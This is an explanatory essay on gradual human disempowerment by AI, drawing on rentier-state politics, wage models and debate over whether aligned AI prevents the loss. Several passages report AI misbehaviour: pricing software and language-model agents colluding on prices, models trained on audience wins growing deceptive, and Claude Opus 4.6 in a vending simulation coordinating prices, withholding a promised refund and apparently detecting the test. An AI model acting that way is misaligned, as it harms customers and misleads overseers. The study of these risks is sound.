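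Jonas would probably have denied that such an agent really has aims. In an essay on cybernetics, he distinguished between serving a purpose and having one, using the example of a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. The torpedo serves its makers' purpose. Jonas thought that only a living thing, which has to keep itself alive, has a purpose of its own. He may be right, but the torpedo threatens the ship either way. Gradual disempowerment likewise requires machines that do the work, whether or not they have aims.

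Writing about AI risk is often criticized for treating AI as humanlike. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the hidden assumptions behind claims that AI threatens humanity's existence. According to a summary by Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, many authors rely on humanlike conceptions of AI, and some attribute consciousness or sentience to computers. This criticism has more force against stories in which a machine decides to seize power than against gradual disempowerment, in which people keep giving AI work.

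If AI agents come to have aims of their own, people would be worse off than in Jonas's account. When a town rebuilds itself around the car, drivers lose control that nobody else gains. But AI agents could gain the influence people lose, and might use it to keep people from regaining it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will voluntarily give AIs more and more power until AIs control the future, even if each AI does what its users and developers want. It argues that humanity would be unlikely to survive that for long.

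Fernando Henriques's *Entre a destruição e a redenção* (2025) applies Jonas to the more familiar fear of a hostile superintelligence. Henriques defends the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. Henriques appeals to Jonas's rule that bad forecasts should count for more than good ones. On this reasoning, humanity ends if Yudkowsky is right and developers continue, while the world loses only some technological progress if he is wrong and they stop.

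"Merely" may be too strong, since that progress could include medicines that save many lives, but Jonas didn't allow people to gamble with humanity's existence for such gains. His argument is harder to apply to a slow loss of influence. The catastrophe Yudkowsky describes comes from a technological failure, a machine that doesn't do what its makers want, and training that machine would be one identifiable gamble. But when one ministry after another lets AI sort its applications, no single ministry is gambling with humanity's existence.

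## Do institutions serve people only because they need them?

As more ministries let AI sort applications, they need fewer clerks. This threatens citizens' influence only if governments treated citizens well partly because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need may have done more than elections to make governments serve their citizens' interests. Their argument allows institutions to have other reasons to serve people, such as votes, laws and sympathy, but it requires those reasons to be too weak on their own.

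### Taxes, soldiers and votes

The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), argued that war forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects. After about 1750, armies grew so large that hiring foreign soldiers became less attractive. Rulers drafted their own people instead, and taxed them to pay for the armies. People resisted in ways that ranged from hiding to open rebellion. Rulers used force against them but also made concessions, and citizens' rights and duties grew out of these struggles.

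In 1792 France gave the vote to wage-earning men without property. The main argument was that men who risked their lives for a government should help elect it. But the demand for soldiers also met with hostility. In April 1793, the day before the village of Seysses, near Toulouse, had to choose army recruits, a crowd with sabres and guns went through the street shouting that people should kill the "patriots" who supported the new regime.

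The need for soldiers can't fully explain why states gave people rights and benefits. French women got the vote only in the 1940s, and Tilly dates guaranteed pensions and family allowances to the twentieth century. He also noted that dictators such as Mussolini and Hitler emphasized citizenship, so a government can demand a great deal from its citizens and give them little say in return.

Boucoyannis (2015) disputes the older part of this history in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*. In medieval England, sending representatives to Parliament began as a duty. The king ordered towns and counties to send people with full power to bind their communities to Parliament's decisions, which often meant heavy taxes. He could do this because he was already strong enough to tax his nobles. Being taxed gave the nobles a reason to attend Parliament and eventually to limit the king's power. In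 France, where local groups could bargain hard, no lasting national system of representation developed.

If this is right, weak rulers did not create parliaments by trading rights for money. But Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may explain how rights later spread to more people, which matters most here because gradual disempowerment concerns ordinary people more than barons. Her account also has the unwelcome implication that in a state funded by taxes from AI companies, the companies' owners would have the strongest reason to demand a say.

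Being needed can even make people less free. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population and left landlords everywhere short of labour. In England they failed to hold wages down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. Further east, landlords gradually bound peasants more tightly to the land. Employers who need workers can pay them or force them to stay, so being needed protects people only if they can refuse.

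### Governments that live on oil

Tilly contrasted taxes collected at home with revenue drawn directly from exports. Political scientists call a state that relies largely on payments from abroad a rentier state. In Hazem Beblawi's definition, the money also goes directly to the government, and only a few people help to produce it. Giacomo Luciani argued that such a government can tax its people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say.

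The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for income, religion, earlier democracy score and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. His results suggested that a country as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually pays them directly.

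Oil harmed democracy much less in richer countries. Ross calculated that a new field producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people would lower the country's democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

A footnote in Ross's article weakens the result. Countries differ in many ways that researchers can't measure, and one remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They also looked at 53 resource-dependent countries individually and concluded that resources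 had helped or made no difference in 45 and might have done harm in eight.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. For most of those two centuries, countries produced hardly any oil. As late as 1949, only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person a year. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry or forced better terms on it. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

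Andersen and Ross got similar results with any break between 1982 and 1990, so their finding is less likely to come from picking a date after looking at the data. The results were also similar when they compared each country with itself over time. The timing makes sense too, because oil began to hold back democracy at about the time governments started to collect the revenue.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied the process in reverse by following 36 countries past their peak year of oil production. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. Many other countries also became more democratic in those decades, so a better measure is their gain of about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years, relative to the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell after the peak, and protests for democracy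 became more common. Political upheaval can also cut oil production, so the causation could run the other way, but these countries had shown no unusual movement towards democracy in the ten years before the peak.

Smith and Waldner, however, argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence disappears once they correct for which small states survived. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that promote democracy. Some of the apparent effect of oil may therefore come from institutions that predate it.

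Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil in the 1960s, and it still is one. Guyana is a harder test because it is poorer and its democracy is less secure. It began producing oil in 2019, in enormous quantities for a country of about 800,000 people. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, though only a few years have passed.

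Oil money has probably helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. This makes oil a weaker basis for predicting what AI will do to countries like the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. If governments collected their taxes from companies that used AI rather than from workers, they would no longer earn a return on schools. Parents might still want human teachers, but the people with money would have no reason to pay for them.

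*The Intelligence Curse* gives several reasons to expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs officials and soldiers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI would keep improving, and could replace the officials and soldiers too.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like these two. But Norwegians are among the best-governed people in the world, so a change in revenue sources can show at most that a government depends less on its people, not that it has stopped serving them.

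Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two dictators can behave with similar amounts of money. Drago and Laine take this comparison from political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's inner circle kept most of the money.

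Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity largely by the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back concessions made out of fear, and that surveillance and armed drones would make revolts hopeless. They may be right, but then the danger would come mostly from AI surveillance and weapons, and much less from a change in who pays taxes.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion but presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome. In Carvalho's view, rich countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution after industrialization had disrupted people's lives. Owners of capital and workers have always needed each other. If AI ended this dependence, the rich would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income.

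No oil state has ever stopped needing people, so we can't learn from oil states what would happen if a government did. Oil money makes a government less dependent on taxing its people, but it still depends on them in most other ways. Oil states also sell to foreigners who earn their money some other way, and there would be no such buyers if AI replaced workers everywhere at about the same time.

Another difference may help people. Oil money often goes directly to the government, whereas AI revenue goes first to private companies, which the government would have to tax to get a share. If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters a great deal. Companies that resisted the government might limit its power, as nobles once limited kings, though not necessarily for anyone else's benefit.

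### Pensioners and migrants

Institutions already do a lot for people whose work they don't need. In 1909 Britain began paying pensions of up to five shillings a week to poor people aged 70 and over, out of general taxation. Rich countries now spend an average of about 8% of their national output on public pensions. Pensioners vote, so Drago and Laine's second reason explains some of this support. It doesn't explain as well why many governments also support children who are so severely disabled that they will never work or vote.

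But these people live among workers and voters who have their own reasons to protect them, so their treatment doesn't show who would protect everyone if nobody's work mattered.

Qatar comes closer to that situation. Roughly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Qatari citizens, whose labour the country could largely do without, get free health care and well-paid government jobs. Until 2020, the migrants building the World Cup stadiums needed their employers' permission to change jobs.

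This is nearly the opposite of what the premise predicts. Part of the reason is that Qatar needs migrants in general but can easily replace any one of them. The rest is probably that a state can treat its own people well because they are its own. But Qatari citizens have little say in who governs them, so their situation is better evidence that people without useful work can stay comfortable than that they can stay influential.

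The strong claim, that institutions serve people only because they need them, is therefore false. The weaker claim is still plausible, because institutions' need for people has often given people the means to win rights, and nobody knows how well those rights would survive without that need.

### Wages when machines can do every job

Whether people will stop being needed as workers is partly an economic question. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph, based on a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in which AI first raises wages and then makes them collapse some time before machines can do everything.

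The model divides all work into tasks, from simple to complex, and machines learn the simple ones first. Doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing less of another. Meanwhile, investors keep adding machines. In the scenario that matters here, there is a limit to how complex human work can be, so machines eventually learn all of it.

A simple version has *L* workers and *M* machines, and a machine does any task it has learned exactly as well as a worker. If machines can do a share *a* of the tasks and workers do the rest, one reasonable formula for output is

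*Y* = 1 / (*a*²/*M* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*).

The wage is the output one more worker would add, *Y*²(1 − *a*)²/*L*². Once machines can do everything, workers and machines are interchangeable and output is *M* + *L*. The numbers below are invented. There are 100 workers, and each earned 1 before there were any machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
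| 50% | 100 | 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 1,250 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 95% | 10,000 | 8,677 | 18.8 | 22% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 20,100 | 1.0 | 0.5% |

In the third row, workers do very well because only they can do the last 5% of tasks, and thousands of machines are of little use until somebody does them. The fourth row has just as many machines, but they can now do all but 1% of tasks. With all 100 workers left to do that 1%, they are no longer scarce, and their wage falls by about 95%. Wages are highest just before this fall, so someone judging by wages alone would not have expected it.

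Workers end with the wage they started with, in an economy about 200 times as large as before there were machines. Wages stop falling at that level because the model leaves out land, energy and anything else that investors can't make more of. Korinek and Suh find that shortages of such things can push wages lower. They also find that wages could rise forever if there were always enough harder tasks left for people. The model therefore shows what would happen if machines learned every task, not that wages will collapse. In that case, the fall could come suddenly after a long rise. Restrepo's model also assumes that machines can learn every task, and in it wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

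### Living on capital or transfers

In the last row of the table, the machines earn 20,000 of the total 20,100. If the workers owned the machines equally, each would receive 200 on top of a wage of 1. Even if other people owned all the machines, a 9% tax on the machines' earnings would bring each worker's income to 19, slightly more than the best wage in the table. The economy could easily support people, but they would need to own some of the machines or have a claim on those who did.

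Most people today own very little. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and the poorer half hold about 1%. Norway spreads wealth much more widely through its state-owned oil fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. Withdrawing 3% a year, the government's guideline, would provide about $9,000 a year for each Norwegian. But because the state owns the fund, Norwegians benefit from it only as long as the state serves them.

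Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he was allowed to. The dividend was extremely popular, and its recipients could all appeal to elected politicians, but they could not stop the cut. Still, Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, so voters seem able to preserve a payment of this kind, at least while politicians need their votes.

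Individually owned shares are safer than a payment that politicians set each year, because nobody has to renew them. But they still depend on courts and police who will enforce the owners' rights, and they don't help people who never had any or who sold theirs in a bad year.

Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. This is a real concern if the untaxed companies invest everything they save in tax, but if their owners spend the money on luxuries, the two countries will grow at about the same rate. A tax of 9% would also be much smaller than what many countries collect now, so competition alone probably wouldn't rule out a decent income for everyone.

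### Jobs and wages so far

Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. But another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, and to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots can't explain most of it. Economists have blamed globalization, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

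The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from young workers. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of payroll records covering millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, even after the economists allowed for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used AI mostly to replace work rather than to help with it. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic may explain some of the decline, but the economists still found a decline when they left out technology firms.

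Other studies have found little effect on jobs or pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. By the end of 2024, chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed jobs, although they saw tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

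These findings are compatible. Workers in their early twenties in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a lot of work without changing the national figures much. Companies can also stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. Most of the data come from before companies had widely adopted agents that can finish long tasks by themselves, so the data are a poor guide to what such agents will do. In the table above, labour's share was also the same whether machines could do half of the tasks or 80%.

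## Would well-aligned AI prevent the loss?

An AI agent that takes over someone's job could still work for that person's benefit. If every agent faithfully served somebody, people might still get what they wanted from companies and governments that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to stop gradual disempowerment, and much of the debate about their paper has been over that claim.

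### The case for faithful assistants

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, makes one of the fullest replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He first argues that even if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition wouldn't force them to give that capital to machines, because an owner can let AI run a company unsupervised and still keep the profits. As long as people had most of the money, they would also decide which films and ideas found a market.

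They would also have good advice. Suppose a minister is thinking of letting AI run the civil service. A truthful and very capable assistant could warn that, under this plan, ministers would soon be signing whatever the system put in front of them. A minister who wanted to keep power would then choose a different plan, even without public spirit or anyone else's agreement. Davidson adds that a slow danger, unlike a sudden coup, gives people time to study it and respond with AI's help.

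On this view, people don't need to make the decisions. Davidson compares keeping humans in charge to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI. The remaining dangers are that AI isn't faithful and that a few people end up with all the power. Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if engineers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either of those.

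Competition might still push well-advised people into choices they would all regret. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove much of this pressure. The economist Ronald Coase held that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could make a deal that left both better off. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs too much. Krier expects personal AI agents to cut these costs enormously. A delivery truck's agent could pay a "clean air fee" to a street where a child has asthma, or take another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a bloc almost instantly and set a price for a factory's emissions.

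The 100 firms that handed their decisions to AI could use the same method. Their agents could draft a contract that penalized handovers heavily enough to deter them and took effect only if all 100 firms signed. A firm that refused would prevent the contract from taking effect and end up as badly off as everyone else, so each would do better to sign. If this worked in general, AI would free people trapped by competition as well as advise them.

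### Who enforces the deal

The firms' contract needs a court to enforce it. Companies usually have one, but governments often don't. Krier concedes that people with political power can't make a binding promise not to exploit it later, since no higher authority can enforce the promise. Economists call this the problem of the political Coase theorem. He hopes that public records of agents' agreements would discourage cheating, which seems right as long as somebody can still punish the cheat.

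Good advice did not solve this problem for the navies of the 1920s. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, because an unlimited race would have been ruinously expensive. The limits held for more than a decade, although the navies went on competing in cruisers. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. All three governments had understood the race well enough to limit battleships, but the United States and Britain had no way to hold Japan to the agreement once its leaders no longer wanted it.

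According to *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, to make deals that benefit everyone involved, coalitions of people and AI would have to understand how the world works, know their own interests, bargain efficiently, and have technology that gave them good reason to trust each other's promises. Faithful AI would clearly help with the first two and probably the third. It might also help with trust, for instance by inspecting a rival's data centres without revealing the rival's secrets. But someone would have to invent the technology for such inspections and persuade the rival to accept it, and an assistant's loyalty to its own user does not ensure either.

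Loyalty could even make the loss harder to prevent, because an AI agent that faithfully represents one side may bluff and threaten on that side's behalf. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that successfully aligning AI systems isn't enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures between them, and that developers can't safely leave the problem for the systems to solve.

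Davidson's best answer is that few parties would have to agree. A handful of countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and all their leaders would want to avoid losing control. This is a good reason to expect them to prevent an outcome that would ruin them all, but a much weaker reason to expect a deal that protects anyone else.

### Wanting what weakens you

People also want things that conflict. Someone may want to stay in control of their affairs but not to think about them. An assistant that respects the second wish can be perfectly obedient while its user gradually loses control. If it overrides that wish, it is steering the user, and its developers have decided which of the user's wishes count. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, which suggests that the obedient assistant would sell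 better.

Davidson imagines something similar when he argues the other side's case. In his scenario, people choose assistants that play down distant dangers, treat warnings from anyone else as attacks on their status, and come to believe that what happens in 20 years is not their concern. He thinks there would also be pressure in the other direction, because people whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and others would copy those who were flourishing.

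The history of smoking gives some support to both sides. British researchers published strong evidence that cigarettes caused lung cancer in 1950, but about 45% of British adults still smoked in 1974, falling to about 12% by 2023. People acted on honest advice, with help from taxes and bans, but it took them decades. That may be soon enough for a habit that individuals can give up at any time, but it might be too late to prevent a loss of influence that nobody can reverse after a certain point.

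Better bargaining doesn't help much here, because an agent bargains for what its user wants. If the user would gladly sell some influence, a good agent will get a good price. Krier himself mentions a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because the farmer needs money now. Something like this happened in Russia after 1992, when the government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying people's savings, and many quickly sold their vouchers, which helped managers and a few investors gain control of the companies. A faithful adviser might have told people to keep their vouchers, but a family that needed food would still have had a good reason to sell.

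### Faithful to whom?

Many AI systems will work for companies and governments, whose interests differ from those of the people they deal with. An AI system that handles benefit claims and is faithful to a ministry will apply the ministry's rules, however unfair claimants find them. It is also unclear what being faithful to a ministry means. If the system obeyed the minister personally, one politician would gain power that clerks and lawyers used to check. If it served the institution, the minister might end up only approving the system's decisions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud asks how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads.

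Kings don't fit well as an example of a loss that nobody notices. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649, James II fled in 1688, and the French guillotined Louis XVI in 1793. Later British monarchs gave up power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. A minister with a truthful AI assistant would be better informed than any of these monarchs, and could change the purpose of the ministry's AI before it became too powerful. So it is hard to see why the people who control the most powerful systems would let those systems push them aside.

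It is much easier to see how everyone else could lose their influence. Davidson accepts that owners, executives and officials could end up with nearly all the power, even if they never set out to seize it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that giving some people control of an aligned AGI would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, and that plausibly nobody could be trusted with so much. If the optimists are right about everything else, humanity as a whole would keep its influence because a few people did, even though most people had lost theirs.

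Citizens could have agents too, but what an agent can get for its user depends on what the user starts with. Suppose a factory earns its owner 10 million by polluting a town and does the residents 6 million of harm. If the residents have a right to clean air, the owner must pay them at least 6 million to pollute. If the owner has a right to pollute, the residents would have to offer at least 10 million to stop it, which is more than clean air is worth to them, so they bear the harm. Bargaining works perfectly and the factory runs in both cases, but the residents get money only if they start with the right to clean air.

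Krier recognizes this and wants democratic politics to decide which rights people start with. That is sensible while governments still respond to voters. But if governments stopped responding, citizens would have little to offer in return for better rights, and easier bargaining wouldn't give them more to offer.

Even a well-meant AI assistant can harm people it isn't assisting. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests this in small simulated worlds where an AI tries to increase one person's control over their surroundings. The AI could leave a second person with less control. Training it to help both people reduced the problem but made it less helpful to the first, so a company selling personal assistants might not choose to train them this way.

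### Petrol stations that stopped competing

Some of the best evidence on what happens when many automated systems each work as intended comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the price changes that stations must report to the competition authority. They had no list of stations that had bought the software, so they looked for stations that had abruptly changed their behaviour, such as by responding much faster to rivals' prices.

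In the 2020 version of their study, adopting the software raised a station's profit margin by about 9% on average, but only if the station had competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. If margins had risen because the programs predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

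The economists couldn't see inside the software, and stations that adopted it may have differed from others in ways that also affected their margins. They tried to correct for these differences by using the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. Simulations make the explanation more plausible. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices without communicating. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then returned to high prices.

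As far as anyone can tell, the petrol software was aligned with its buyers, who wanted higher profits and got them at drivers' expense. This is a problem for both sides of the debate. The programs escaped a competitive trap, as optimists hope AI agents will, but the competition had been keeping petrol cheap. The authority publishes station prices through apps so that drivers can shop around, but the apps are a poor substitute for an agent that could bargain, and they did not prevent the rise in margins.

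Language models can do the same. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. Prices settled above the competitive level, and were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profitability than when they mentioned that lower prices sell more. A manager could write either instruction without intending to fix prices. Real markets usually have more than two sellers and less predictable customers, so the experiment doesn't show how often such agents would keep prices high in practice.

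### Competing for an audience

Firms that can't avoid competing may win by deceiving people. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small open-weight language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, simulating a panel of people, chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the two small models on the winning versions.

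| What the model competed for | Gain | Rise in deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

The last figure means disinformation nearly tripled, from a low starting rate. The simulated audience also couldn't return a disappointing product or remember who had lied to it, so the experiment leaves out most of what keeps real sellers honest.

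El and Zou told these models to stay truthful, but they became less truthful with training, so they were not aligned in the ordinary sense. Better alignment techniques would make honesty easier to achieve, but a company would still have to want it. The training improved what a seller would measure, and a company that insisted on an honest model would have had to give up about 6% of its sales to a competitor that didn't.

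### Groups of agents

Several experiments suggest that agents acting for their own users often fail to cooperate, though this failure is not inevitable. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave groups of language-model agents a shared resource, such as a lake whose fish recovered each month if the agents left enough of them. The best model they tested sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both results support the idea that better communication and foresight can prevent a collapse.

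More reasoning ability doesn't always make agents more cooperative, however. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents choose between contributing to a common pot and keeping their money. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often cooperated less than some ordinary chat models. They seem to have reasoned that each agent gains by letting the others pay. These models are now old, and newer ones may anticipate more of the consequences, but it would be unwise to assume that agents will cooperate simply because they are clever.

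In February 2026, a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did cooperate with its rivals, at its customers' expense. The company Andon Labs had several agents run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance. Claude persuaded its competitors to coordinate prices. It also promised a customer a refund and didn't send it. The model followed its instructions closely, but few owners would want an employee to break the law for them. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had detected that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real money.

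Telling agents not to collude may have little effect. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had language models run competing firms in a simulated market, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Without special rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs, and a written prohibition in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. When the researchers added a system that watched for collusion and imposed penalties, the share fell to 5.6%. This is encouraging for governing groups of agents, but the system had a complete record of a small artificial market, and the firms could not appeal, evade or lobby against its penalties.

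## Would people notice, and could they take control back?

Penalties for collusion work only if someone notices the collusion and has the power to punish it. Similarly, people could reverse a gradual loss of influence only if they noticed it, wanted their influence back and were still able to take it. Critics of the gradual accounts expect people to do this long before it is too late.

### Feedback that slows things down

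Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm treat people as onlookers and include only feedback that makes the danger worse, such as lobbying by companies that profit from replacing people. But layoffs can also lead workers to organize and voters to demand limits, and either would slow the replacement down.

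He adds that people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it has already done. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Alarm about AI could likewise lead people to restrict it before it had changed much. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. He also expects the effects of AI to differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, so he considers a uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

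This is a good objection to any account in which nobody resists, but a weaker reason for optimism, because people who resist can lose. One of Jedlička's examples is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and the machines stayed. Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it, and he accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

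Differences between countries seem more reassuring. A country that kept people in charge would show everyone else what they had given up, and it would still have people who knew how to run things. But it would have to survive competition from countries that had handed more control to AI.

### Time to adjust

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. A new capability takes effect slowly because developers have to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use the product, and organizations and laws have to adapt.

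Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a guide to the essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In it, they argue that risks arise when people use AI, not when developers build it, which gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to intervene. They also argue that most limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design. They don't expect anyone to predict AI's effects on society, and they want institutions that can respond quickly to unforeseen harms.

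Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption is now out of date. They pointed out in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried a model that reasons at length on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI added such models. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. But revenue from the most advanced models has grown very quickly since then, so adoption no longer looks slow everywhere. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first and still end up unlike those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

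According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, they consider systemic risks such as inequality and concentrated power the most pressing. So they disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether institutions will respond in time. Slow adoption helps, but gradual disempowerment is slow too, and the extra time is useful only if people know that something needs fixing.

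### Voters, schools and strikes

Americans have noticed AI. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the publication Transformer, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favoured AI safety did well. Transformer considered strong AI laws much more likely as a result, though they would still need President Trump's signature.

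Some institutions have already told people to stop using AI. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Schools are a favourable case for taking back control, because teachers can enforce a rule during lessons and still know how to teach without AI. They have much less control over homework.

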